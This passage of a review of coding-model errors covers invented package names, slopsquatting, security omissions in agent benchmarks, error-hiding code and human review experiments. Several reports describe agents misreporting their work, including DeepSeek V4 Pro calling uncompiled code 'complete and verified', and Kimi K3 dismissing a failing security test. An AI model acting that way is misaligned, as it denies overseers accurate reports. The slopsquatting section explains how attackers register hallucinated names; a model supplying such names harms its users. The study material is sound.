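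The remaining cases add a possible cause of invented names to the theory in the previous section. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and explain inventions as failures to learn a fact. A local import is correct in its original project, but a model can learn from it a name that is wrong almost everywhere else. Finding a name in the training text does not prove that the model learned it there, since the model could have assembled a simple name like `my_class` by itself. Settling the question would require training models with and without the documents concerned, which Ravichander and colleagues leave to future work.

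Models from different companies invent some of the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in his data, but they account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). One possible cause is that the companies all train on similar public pages, including tutorials and forum posts that call a package by an informal name.

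Models also extend naming patterns too far. The JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which a program can import but nobody can install separately, because they come inside the main Ember package. Models still treat them as packages to install. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to load `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, one line before it correctly loaded `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

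Adding, removing or changing one character turns 54 of the 104 shared names into the name of a registered package. These 54 account for more than half of the shared mentions. But similarity is weak evidence that an invented name is a garbled version of the real one. PyPI holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short string is often close to some package by chance. When Churilov allowed two such edits, 81 of the 104 names had a match.

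### Rust, model size and temperature

Packages for the programming language Rust are called crates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports much higher rates of invented names than Churilov found for Python and JavaScript. Six models answered 2,794 tasks, and 22.23% of the crate names in their answers matched no known crate. The rate ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

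Neither model size nor temperature made much difference. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had a rate of 20.41%, and the largest, with 32 billion, had a rate of 20.07%. Raising the temperature had no statistically significant effect, whereas Spracklen's team found that higher temperatures often led to more invented names in Python and JavaScript. The paper's explanation is a shortage of Rust code to learn from. One large public collection of code has about 40 gigabytes of Rust, compared with 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript.

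However, in 45.47% of cases the model had apparently treated part of Rust's standard library as a separate crate rather than inventing a name. The most frequent name was `thread`, with 1,086 occurrences, and `std::thread` is a real module. A Rust program with the line `use std::thread;` can correctly call `thread::spawn`. The paper's three rules for extracting names do not mention matching such a call to its `use` line, so some of these cases may be correct code.

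Five more of the ten most frequent names look like mistakes by the extraction software. `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll` are each a real Rust type or module with a "t" in front, probably because the software misread `\t`, the code for a tab character. These five names account for 1,348 of the 10,779 apparent inventions, or about an eighth. Such an error would affect every model, so it could also make their rates look more alike than they are.

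In *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), however, models with at least 70 billion parameters invented packages significantly less often overall than smaller ones. The study tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust and measured the share of requests that led to at least one invented package. For Rust, this share ranged from 0.22% to 43.08% across the models. There were large exceptions to the effect of size. In Python, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 invented packages for 5.49% of requests and the 70-billion-parameter version for 25.93%.

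*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) suggests how these results might fit together. It covers eight models and four languages, and within each model family the larger version's rate of invented package names was 16 to 21 percentage points lower. From the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to the 6.7-billion one, the rate fell from 35.6% to 12.6% in Python, from 30.0% to 10.2% in JavaScript and from 40.8% to 24.4% in Ruby. In Rust it fell only from 49.1% to 44.8%, and it rose when averaged by prompt. Size may therefore help mainly in languages with plenty of training text. It also seems to matter less among the strongest models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented slightly fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

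### Functions inside a private project

Public packages are easier for a model to use correctly than private code, because their names appear in public text. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to supply 100 calls to public libraries and 100 calls to a project's own functions, all taken from a single internal project at Huawei. On average, the models got 12.75% of the library calls wrong and 85.25% of the calls to the project's functions. These errors include misused functions and wrong arguments as well as invented names.

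The difference fits the account in the previous section, in which a company's internal names never appear in the training text. In one example from a public Java project, the program had to check whether a character in a simulation would react to an event. The project's function for this was `willReact()`, but CodeLlama 7B wrote `getReact()`. The wrong name followed a common convention, since many Java functions that return a value start with "get".

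These percentages are weak evidence about modern coding agents. The models were small and old, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and in the basic condition they saw only a fragment of code. An agent can open the file that defines the function and read its name. But when Chen and colleagues added a list of valid functions to the request, an average of 44% of these models' calls to project functions were still wrong. Missing information was therefore only part of the cause, since the models also failed to use information they were given.

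### Requests that name something nonexistent

In the experiments described so far, the model chose the invented name itself. Krishna and colleagues call this a natural invention. They call an invention induced when the user asks for a package that does not exist and the model writes code that uses it. In their tests, induced inventions were almost twice as common as natural ones, even though the researchers made far fewer attempts to induce them.

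For a larger test of induced inventions, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some named a fictional package, and others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. Seventeen downloadable models refused or flagged the problem in 31% of cases. In another 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. The remaining 54% were inventions, which is the rate mentioned in the first section.

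The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that a program could satisfy, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. When the models hallucinated code for an impossible request, they gave the user no warning 66% of the time. In another 19% of these hallucinations, the model said that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway.

The models hallucinated much less often on impossible mathematics than on fictional packages, and the gap was wider for larger models. Models with up to 7 billion parameters had a hallucination rate of 84% on theoretical impossibilities and 88% on nonexistent packages, functions and similar items. For models with at least 80 billion parameters, the rates were 32% and 61%. A possible explanation is that a model can find a contradiction by reasoning but has to remember, or look up, whether a package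 exists. The smaller models ran in a compressed form that can reduce quality, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Results also varied by registry. The models wrote code for 94% of the fictional npm packages and 87% of the Rust crates, but only 63% of the Python modules and 33% of the Java ones. A misspelled version of a real package name misled them only 14% of the time, so they were evidently more likely to accept a fictional name if it looked normal than if it looked like a mistake.

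DeepSeek V3.2's error rate depended heavily on who supplied the package name. In Churilov's experiment, 4.80% of the packages the model named did not exist. In the experiment by Dasu and colleagues, it wrote code for all 22 nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates named in the prompts. The two rates use different units, but a model's low rate of inventing names does not protect a user who supplies a false one. Such a name could come from an old tutorial, a colleague's faulty memory or the output of another model.

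Hallucination rates also varied with small differences in wording. Requests that began as a task for internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so part of this difference may come from the tasks themselves. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 23%, but on 28 of 361 requests it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered. Eight of those 28 requests were solvable.

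Each of the 17 models answered every request once. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models. The requests were also deliberately difficult, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a programmer will meet an invented package in normal work.

### Solving a different problem

A model can also write code for a different task from the one requested, which Dasu and colleagues call task substitution. The model may solve a related problem, drop one of the conditions or return a well-known solution even though the user has changed the problem. Task substitution accounted for 13% of the hallucinations in their experiment. In 88% of these cases the code could run and used only real libraries, so the false description was the only sign of the error.

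The researchers altered classic exercises to test whether models would repeat familiar solutions. One common exercise asks for the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The altered version accepts only runs with an even number of items, so a model that repeats the textbook answer produces working code for the wrong problem. Only 5% of the responses to altered exercises counted as hallucinations.

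That 5% calls for some caution because an AI judge, rather than a test suite, graded the answers, and each type of request had at most 20 examples. The judge agreed with human graders on 94% of the overall verdicts in a sample, but on only 67% of the labels for types of behaviour, such as task substitution. The requests were also short and stated the alteration openly. A condition in the middle of a long specification could be easier to miss, but this experiment didn't test that.

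In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the code would run and only a claim about it was false. The model typically wrote ordinary code with real libraries and attached the fictional name to it. A registry check finds nothing wrong with such a program, but the user believes it uses the nonexistent package or feature.

Extra behaviour on top of a correct solution is harder to find in benchmarks. One example is the second exemption that GPT-5 added to a Java repair in the study by Cai and colleagues. Test suites mostly check that the requested behaviour is present, so additions can go unnoticed unless they break something. Studies of real commits, covered in a later section, give a better view of unrequested code.

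### Willison's argument and the slopsquatting reply

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, argues that people worry too much about invented names. He uses "hallucination" only for references to nonexistent things. When a program calls a nonexistent function, it stops with an error. The programmer can fix the call or paste the error back into the model, and a coding agent does this automatically. Readers of ordinary prose get no such error and must look up every doubtful fact themselves. Willison concludes that the real danger is mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, and he advises programmers to run the code and test it by hand.

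Willison's argument depends on the faulty line running and on somebody seeing the error. The catch-all handler in the refund program, for example, would hide the error. An invented function in a rarely used part of a program can go months without being called. Willison warns about branches that seldom run, which is one reason he wants people to test by hand.

In slopsquatting, an attacker asks popular models for code, collects the names of packages that do not exist, and registers one of them. The next user who receives that name from a model can then install the package without an error. Spracklen and colleagues stress that checking names against a registry does not help at this point, because the package exists. The attacker may even have written convincing documentation for it.

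The attack is cheap. Registering a name is free, and Churilov estimates that his 199,840 answers and a discarded partial run cost about $1,160. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) demonstrates the attack outside programming libraries, in a store for plug-ins that extend AI assistants. Rust offers slightly more protection than Python or JavaScript, because naming a crate in the source code doesn't download it unless somebody also adds it to the project's list of dependencies.

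Willison and Spracklen's team are mostly describing different cases:

| What the model writes | Likely result | Whose argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| An invented function in a real library or private project | An error when the call runs | Willison's |
| An invented package that nobody has registered | An error at installation or import | Willison's, until someone registers it |
| An invented package that an attacker has registered | Installation succeeds and malicious code can run | Spracklen and colleagues' |
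| A name that belongs to an unrelated real package | Installation succeeds, and the calls probably fail later | Willison's, with a delay |
| An invented function behind a handler that discards errors | No visible error | Neither |

In the fourth case, from the experiment by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. PyPI has a package of that name, but it is unrelated to oscilloscopes.

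How often the third case occurs depends on how many invented names attackers register. In April 2026, Churilov mistakenly published his list of names that all five models invented, and it stayed public for six months. By November, someone had registered one of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 names outside it, about 1% in both groups. Publication had no visible effect, but the comparison was too small to rule one out. The main test, which used closely matched names, could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

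Security researchers also register names to keep attackers out, so a registered name is not necessarily an attack. Of the 25 registrations, Churilov could confirm that one had carried malware, which npm then removed. The one package from the shared list was empty, and another was an empty placeholder. He did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had been used for malware before the experiment. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with placeholders, and the other ten were on PyPI, which had removed them.

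Across the five models, about 4.4% of package mentions were invented, and about 1.1% of the invented names were registered within six months. If models mention those names as often as other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 is an invented name that someone will register within six months, whether for legitimate or malicious purposes. Willison's argument therefore holds for the great majority of invented packages, but a single malicious installation can do far more damage than thousands of import errors.

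## Benchmark experiments on missing checks and missing features

Researchers can detect an invented package by looking up its name in a registry, but to measure omissions they have to decide beforehand what the code should contain and then test for it. Most experiments on omissions concern security, because public records of old vulnerabilities show which checks programmers have forgotten.

### Repairs that keep the unsafe call

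Bai and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks. An agent framework is the software around a model that gives it tools and divides up the work. Three used a single agent, and four split the job among roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. In 85 of the tasks, the frameworks had to write a secure version of a short insecure program, and in the other 65 they had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. The researchers dropped 20 runs that crashed, timed out or stopped early, which left 1,030 results.

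In 252 of these, the code parsed and passed the functional checks but failed the security scanner or the exploitability score. One of the researchers reviewed all 252 by hand and rejected 82 as false alarms, leaving 170 silent failures.

| Type | Cases | Share | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 48.2% | Lacks a protection that the task called for |
| Introduction | 52 | 30.6% | Adds a weakness that the original code did not have |
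| Inadequacy | 36 | 21.2% | Adds a protection that an attacker can get around |

The command-injection task from the first section follows a common pattern. A program might join the word `ping` to whatever a user types and pass the result to a shell, the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands. If the user enters `example.com; rm report.txt`, the shell runs two commands, and the second deletes a file. The agent kept the shell call and added a length check, which gives little protection because a short malicious command fits within the limit. A safe repair would pass the program name and the input to the operating system separately, so that no shell interprets them.

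The Python scanner, Bandit, flagged the shell call, and so did the exploitability score, which adds up points for risky patterns in the text of the code. With the published weights, a patch like this one would get 3 points for keyboard input and 10 for running a system command. The rule multiplies the 10 by 1.5 because the patch also takes outside input, and by 1.3 because the call matches the weakness named in the task, which makes 19.5. It adds 10 points because the original flaw remains. If the length limit counts as one safe practice, it subtracts 2, for a total of 30.5. A person reviews any patch that scores 15 or more.

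Both filters work by matching suspicious code. In 42 of the 82 omissions, the agent had kept an unsafe call already in the program, so the scanner had something to match. Only 22 omissions involved a whole protective control being missing. Their average score was 5.8, far below the threshold, so Bandit probably flagged most of them. A missing permission check often involves no suspicious call, so neither filter would detect it. Omissions may therefore make up more than 48.2% of the silent failures these agents produced.

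Partial protections had the highest average score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. In one partial protection, an agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as plain text. If the permitted folder is `/data/public`, checking only that a path starts with that text would also accept `/data/public-old/secrets`. A reader who sees such a check may assume the problem is solved.

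### How an omission in a plan reaches the final code

In one multi-agent run, the task was to return a file that the user named. The planner divided it into reading the file and formatting the response, and left out the need to restrict the user to a particular folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder's path. A user could then enter `../` to read files outside the folder. The reviewer checked that the program did everything in the plan, and approved it.

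Bai and colleagues traced 31 of the 115 multi-agent failures to a plan in this way. Another 29 began when an architect agent left a protection out of the design, and in 27 the design introduced a weakness. All 27 came from the frameworks ChatDev and MetaGPT, which also generate configuration files and other material that nobody requested. Splitting the work among roles made little difference to the share of omissions, which was 47.0% for multi-agent frameworks and 50.9% for single agents.

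The reviewer role rarely flagged the flaw in these cases, but the sample can't show how good the reviewers were. It contains only failures that remained in the final patch, so it leaves out any flaw that a reviewer caught and the engineer fixed.

The 170 failures among 1,030 results also do not give a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues picked tasks to find as many kinds of failure as possible. In the last of three rounds, they looked for patterns that had been rare until then. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so they may be closer to repeated runs of a single system than to seven independent tests. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same weakness in place, and those cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. Omissions are also common with a newer model. An experiment on AI reviewers, covered in a later section, counted 76 omissions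 among 154 patches from GPT-5.4.

### Programs that work but can be attacked

Other researchers have built benchmarks that attack the finished program instead of looking for suspicious code. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle users' requests. They combined 28 application descriptions with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks. They used functional tests to check whether each program worked, and attacks written by security experts to try to break it. A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives may still have a weakness that the attacks didn't target.

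*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on existing projects instead of new programs. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 requests for features in Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and tested the result for function and security. One request was for the password-checking code in Django, a web framework. The agent's version gave correct answers but returned at once when an account had no usable password. An attacker could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist.

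*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of the three benchmarks and requires the most code. It makes three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages: fill in the affected functions, rewrite the affected files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The specifications describe what the software should do but don't mention security.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems tested | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
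|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, February 2025 | 392 | 11 models | At most about 60% | At most 35% |
| SusVibes, December 2025 | 186 | 12 combinations of model and framework | 12.9% to 57.0% | 3.8% to 12.9% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, October 2026 | 450 | Six agents | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but in each row about half or more of the working programs were open to attack. In SusVibes, the share was 79.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework, the agent that produced the most working programs.

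These percentages come from tasks where a mistake is likely. SusVibes and the benchmark by Wu and colleagues consist entirely of features that somebody had already written insecurely, so the original human versions would score zero for security. The results can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, or how often an ordinary request leads to a vulnerability. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, published a pass rate of about 56% in 2026, which also depends on the choice of tasks.

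Missing features are harder to separate from other errors, because a functional test fails whether a feature is absent or wrong. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues sorted older models' mistakes on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Their categories include a missing condition, one missing step and several missing steps. The first category in their chart is several missing steps for CodeGen-16B and code that takes the wrong approach for GPT-3.5. Five of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested passed the functional tests on about nine in ten tasks, so outright missing features seem fairly uncommon when a recent agent has a detailed specification.

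### Ordinary checks and unstated rules

The six agents protected against some kinds of weakness much better than against others. Wu and colleagues grouped the weaknesses into eight families and pooled the results. The table gives the share of attempts that produced working code without the weakness.

| Weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
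| Unsafe handling of paths and uploaded files | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 19.0% |
| Missing or wrong access control | 18.3% |
| Missing validation and limits | 14.6% |
| Server fetches an address it should refuse | 2.4% |
| Response reveals private data | 0.7% |

A task from libheif, a library for reading images, shows why memory errors rank near the top. Six agents had to write code that follows a chain of references from one image to another. The list of references can be empty in a damaged file. Five of the agents handled that case. Qwen3.8-Max, one of the five, didn't mention it in its working notes and handled it simply because its loop stops at an empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first item without checking that there was one, and its program crashed on every malformed image in the test.

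Wu and colleagues contrast this with LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a user's own server. The code had to fetch whatever an address pointed to, including `file://` addresses, which refer to files on the server itself. The LocalAI developers' fix was a single check that the file is inside the models folder, but none of the six agents wrote that check. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, because anyone who could submit an address could read the server's list of user accounts.

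It seems fair to count the missing file-access check as an omission, even though the specification didn't restrict which files the server may read and the benchmark's designers left such rules out on purpose. Hardly anyone who runs a server wants strangers to read its private files, and an experienced programmer would add the check or ask about it. The refund request was similarly incomplete, since it didn't say what to do with an unreadable amount, but in that case the two groups of users wanted different things. The case for counting an omission is also weaker for some rules about private data, because only the project's owners know which fields a response may contain. Missing access rules have also exposed data in live applications, as the section on incident reports describes.

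Wu and colleagues' specifications could have made the secure answer harder to find, because Qwen3.8-Max drafted them from the vulnerable version of each program without seeing the fix. A second agent and five security experts then removed any sentence that required the vulnerable design or gave away the repair, but some bias toward the original design could remain. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, although its model came third of the six.

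### Omissions that models may copy

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence for the theory section's suggestion that a model can leave out a check by accurately imitating code that lacks it. Their security experts read 20 failed attempts by each of six agents. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including its vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other model, although it had the highest overall score for secure code.

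Some models did better on larger tasks, although these might be expected to leave more room for mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working and secure code for 20.0% of the tasks that involved filling gaps in existing functions, and for 30.7% of those that involved rebuilding part of a project. Wu and colleagues suggest that code around a gap leads the agent to recreate the original, while an agent that starts afresh chooses its own checks. This seems similar to the experiment by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini left 42 unsafe calls in place, except that GPT-4o-mini had been shown the flawed code.

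But the pattern doesn't hold for every agent. Claude Fable 5's result rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. As with invented names, a match with published code doesn't prove that the model remembered it, particularly when the passage is short and conventional.

### Reminders, hints and vague requests

If agents leave out protections because nobody mentions them, a reminder should help. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

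| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | Not tested |

For three of the four models, a one-sentence reminder prevented many omissions with almost no loss of function. These models could evidently write many of the checks but had not done so without the reminder. More than half of each model's attempts still failed one of the two test suites. The reminder helped little with private data and forbidden addresses, where the agent has to work out a rule as well as enforce it.

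Zhao and colleagues found much smaller gains, but their standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. With those instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working and secure code for 11.8% of the requests. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised this to 15.1%. When the agent had to list the likely weaknesses itself before starting, the figure was 14.5%, and the share of working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent named about seven types of weakness per task and still often missed the relevant one. Claude 4 Sonnet is also older than the models in the table, so the two experiments don't necessarily conflict.

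Specific requirements may help more than general advice. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of the 28 BaxBench applications, one with direct calls to a model and two with an agent. Across the three runs, attacks succeeded against 22 of 68 programs when the request didn't mention security, and against 9 of 59 when it included security requirements written to match the benchmark's own attacks. When the requirements came from a general database of security rules and weren't matched to the attacks, attacks succeeded against 9 of 53. The groups are small, and some programs dropped out because the security tests could not finish, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

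Vague wording also affects whether code works as intended. Vero and colleagues described each application in two ways, as plain text and in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists every address, input and response. Models made significantly fewer functional errors with the OpenAPI version, even though it was longer, at about 420 tokens on average compared with 280 for the plain text.

None of these benchmarks isolates cases where a model overlooks a requirement stated in a long instruction. Doing so would require keeping one requirement fixed while varying the amount of text around it. The benchmarks do show agents treating a specification as a complete list of requirements. Kimi K3, which had the highest functional score of the six, left out whatever the specification did not spell out, according to the experts who read its attempts. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes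 dismissed the test as too strict.

Security benchmarks are also becoming training material. *SecureVibe* (2026) trains agents on two newer collections, AutoBaxBench and PatchEval-Gen, and keeps BaxBench and SusVibes for testing. Agents trained this way might learn to add unrequested protections, but a benchmark becomes a less useful measure once models have trained on similar tasks.

### The same missing check in four languages

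The programming language can affect whether anyone notices a missing check. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 faulty programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that seven models wrote for 1,651 programming-contest problems. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it can run, and 34,057 stopped with an error during a test. The study excludes programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

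Integer overflow is a clear example of an error caused by a missing check. A signed 32-bit integer, a common type, can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program uses one to store a total of 2,000,000,000 cents, then adds 200,000,000. The correct total, 2,200,000,000, doesn't fit. A careful programmer would check for this before adding, or choose a larger type. Without the check, a Java program stores −2,094,967,296 and continues. C and C++ don't define the result, and in practice the program often continues with the same wrong number. A Rust program built in the default debug mode stops and reports the overflow.

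| Language | Runtime errors classed as overflow | Share of that language's runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 2,508 of 5,700 | 44.0% |
| Java | 220 of 4,051 | 5.4% |
| C | 145 of 2,955 | 4.9% |
| C++ | 62 of 1,616 | 3.8% |

The figures cover the programs from the standard prompt, without instructions to reason step by step. The same models worked on the same problems in every language, so many of the C, C++ and Java programs probably overflowed too, but without raising an error that would put them in the collection. The table doesn't count these. Part of the gap may also arise because Rust code often uses integers that can't be negative. Subtracting 1 from zero then counts as an overflow, while in another language the result might be an ordinary −1.

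According to a blog post about the research, also titled *Unreliable in Practice?*, Rust turns its overflow checks off by default in release builds, the optimised versions that developers usually give to users. If the code lacks its own check, an overflow that stops the program during testing can therefore produce a wrong total without warning after release.

Programming languages also differ in how they handle unexpected input. If a line is blank or has an unexpected layout, the usual reading functions in C and C++ skip over the gap, and the program may calculate with the wrong values. Java and Rust programs more often stop with a runtime error. Input errors of this kind made up 25.8% of runtime errors in Java and 22.2% in Rust, but only 4.3% in C++ and 1.2% in C.

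Some omissions trigger an error message in every language. In C++, 56.6% of the compilation errors came from a missing import, the line that makes a library available. When the models received the error and tried again, the new version passed every test in only 12.4% of cases. In another 68.0%, the import error was gone but the program still failed. Similarly, replacing the fake package in the refund program only exposes its other faults.

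The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1-mini and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, so they are well behind current agents, which can also compile and test their work. Missing imports may no longer be a problem for stronger models, since gpt-oss made that mistake once in C++ while Gemini 2.0 Flash made it 532 times. A language model classified the errors, and its labels exactly matched human ones in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the programming language and the type of error.

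### Code that hides failure

Programmers can also write code that turns a loud failure into a silent one. The catch-all handler in the refund program did this by discarding errors. Another way is to invent a default value, as in this made-up function that looks up the largest refund a customer may receive:

```python
def refund_limit(customer):
    try:
        return load_limits()[customer]
    except Exception:
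        return 0
```

If the file of limits is missing, the code gives every customer a default limit of 0. The rest of the program treats this as a real limit, so it refuses every refund and reports no problem. A default is reasonable when a missing value is normal and has a known meaning, but here it hides an error by giving customers a false limit.

Parris gives an example of a third pattern, where the program reports success after an error. A function tries to save data, catches the error when saving fails, writes a warning to a log and returns the status "ok". This code lacks what he calls "failure truthfulness", which means that a program's output accurately shows whether it succeeded.

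His comparison of 955 AI-attributed files with 955 human ones, described in the theory section, only partly supports this account. The AI files had more swallowed exceptions, but two other problems were about equally common in both groups: return values that could mean either "nothing found" or "something failed" (30 findings in the AI files and 32 in the human ones) and scattered fallback behaviour (33 and 35). The comparison gives no separate figure for success reported after an error. So there is some evidence that models discard errors more often than people do, but little that they invent more defaults.

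Parris also scanned six business systems that developers built with AI help. He found 4,120 suspicious patterns in 1,643 files. In 1,239 of these patterns, the code caught exceptions too broadly or ignored them. He chose these systems because he had already noticed the problem there, and he had no human-written systems to compare them with. The scan shows that the problem can be widespread in a project, but not that AI caused it.

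Jamie Twiss's missing-column test, also described in the theory section, is closer to an experiment because every model received the same faulty code. The correct response was to say that the column did not exist. A model can instead remove the error by replacing the column with something else, such as the row number, but the program then runs with wrong values in every row. GPT-5 produced plausible but wrong solutions, which shows that asking a model to fix an error can lead to code that conceals it.

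Code with this problem can pass security tests, and the problem can even help it pass. In the libheif task, Kimi K3 handled the empty list by returning a bit depth of zero. Bit depth is the number of bits that store each colour value, so no real image has a depth of zero. The specification did not define the value to return, and the program passed because it no longer crashed. Whether zero is safe depends on how the rest of the program uses it, which the security tests were not designed to examine.

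An agent can also report success when its code does not work. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to rebuild part of a Java program. Its only attempt to compile the file failed because the test environment had no internet connection. It reread the code instead and submitted it as "complete and verified against all spec requirements". The file could not compile because it called `nextEntry()`, an invented name for `getNextEntry()`. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 had the same connection problem, but they found copies of the necessary libraries on the machine and compiled their versions before submitting them.

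## Experiments with human code reviewers

A person reviewing the refund program from the first section can see the call to `round` and ask why it is there, but no line on the screen shows that the duplicate check is missing. To notice that, the reviewer has to remember the word "once" in the request, work out that it requires a record of refunds already paid, and search the code for one. Even then, another part of the system, such as the payment service, might reject duplicates, and a human or model reviewer who sees little beyond the changed lines can't easily rule that out.

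Most experiments on human reviewers used code written by people. These experiments suggest that reviewers find omissions about as often as other faults when they have a full specification to compare with the code, but much less often when they have to think of the missing requirement themselves.

### Readers with a specification

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave programs of up to 365 lines to 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The four programs contained 24 faults of commission, where the existing code was wrong, and 10 faults of omission, where the programmer had forgotten to include something. One program, which maintained a database of publications, never checked that each record had a unique key, an omission similar to the refund program's missing duplicate check.

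Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would run every statement. They received the specification only afterwards, to judge the output.

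Code readers found 56% of the omissions and 54% of the faults of commission. Functional testers found 61% and 54%, and structural testers found 39% and 44%. In 44% of cases, a structural tester found no omissions. Structural tests are designed to run every existing line, so it makes sense that they often miss code that was never written.

The code readers had a specification, and their method made them check the program against it. A reviewer with only a one-line request would have much less to compare the code with, so the result doesn't show that omissions are easy to see in general. The experiment also included only ten omissions, so the averages may depend on which ones the programs contained.

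### A missing check with and without a visible sign

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, came closer to testing what happens when the code contains no hint. They asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a Java change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' holidays. In every copy, the program accepted user input without checking it.

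Eighty of the participants reviewed code in which the danger was visible, because it joined the input directly to a database query. This vulnerability, called SQL injection, lets an attacker change what the query does. The other 66 reviewed a program that used a number from the user without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it try again.

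| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and the two groups found it about equally often (49% and 56%), so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability, so finding one fault may have stopped them from looking for another.

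Familiarity probably explains part of the gap. SQL injection is famous, and many reviewers who found it said it was common and easy to notice. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a visible sign from that of a well-known pattern. A rule that applies to only one business, such as paying each refund once, usually has neither a visible sign nor a well-known pattern.

More reviewers would help, but perhaps less than expected. If each reviewer had an independent 21% chance of noticing the unchecked number, at least one of two reviewers would catch it about 38% of the time, and at least one of five about 70%. Real reviewers often overlook things for the same reasons, so these figures would be too high.

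### Prompts and checklists

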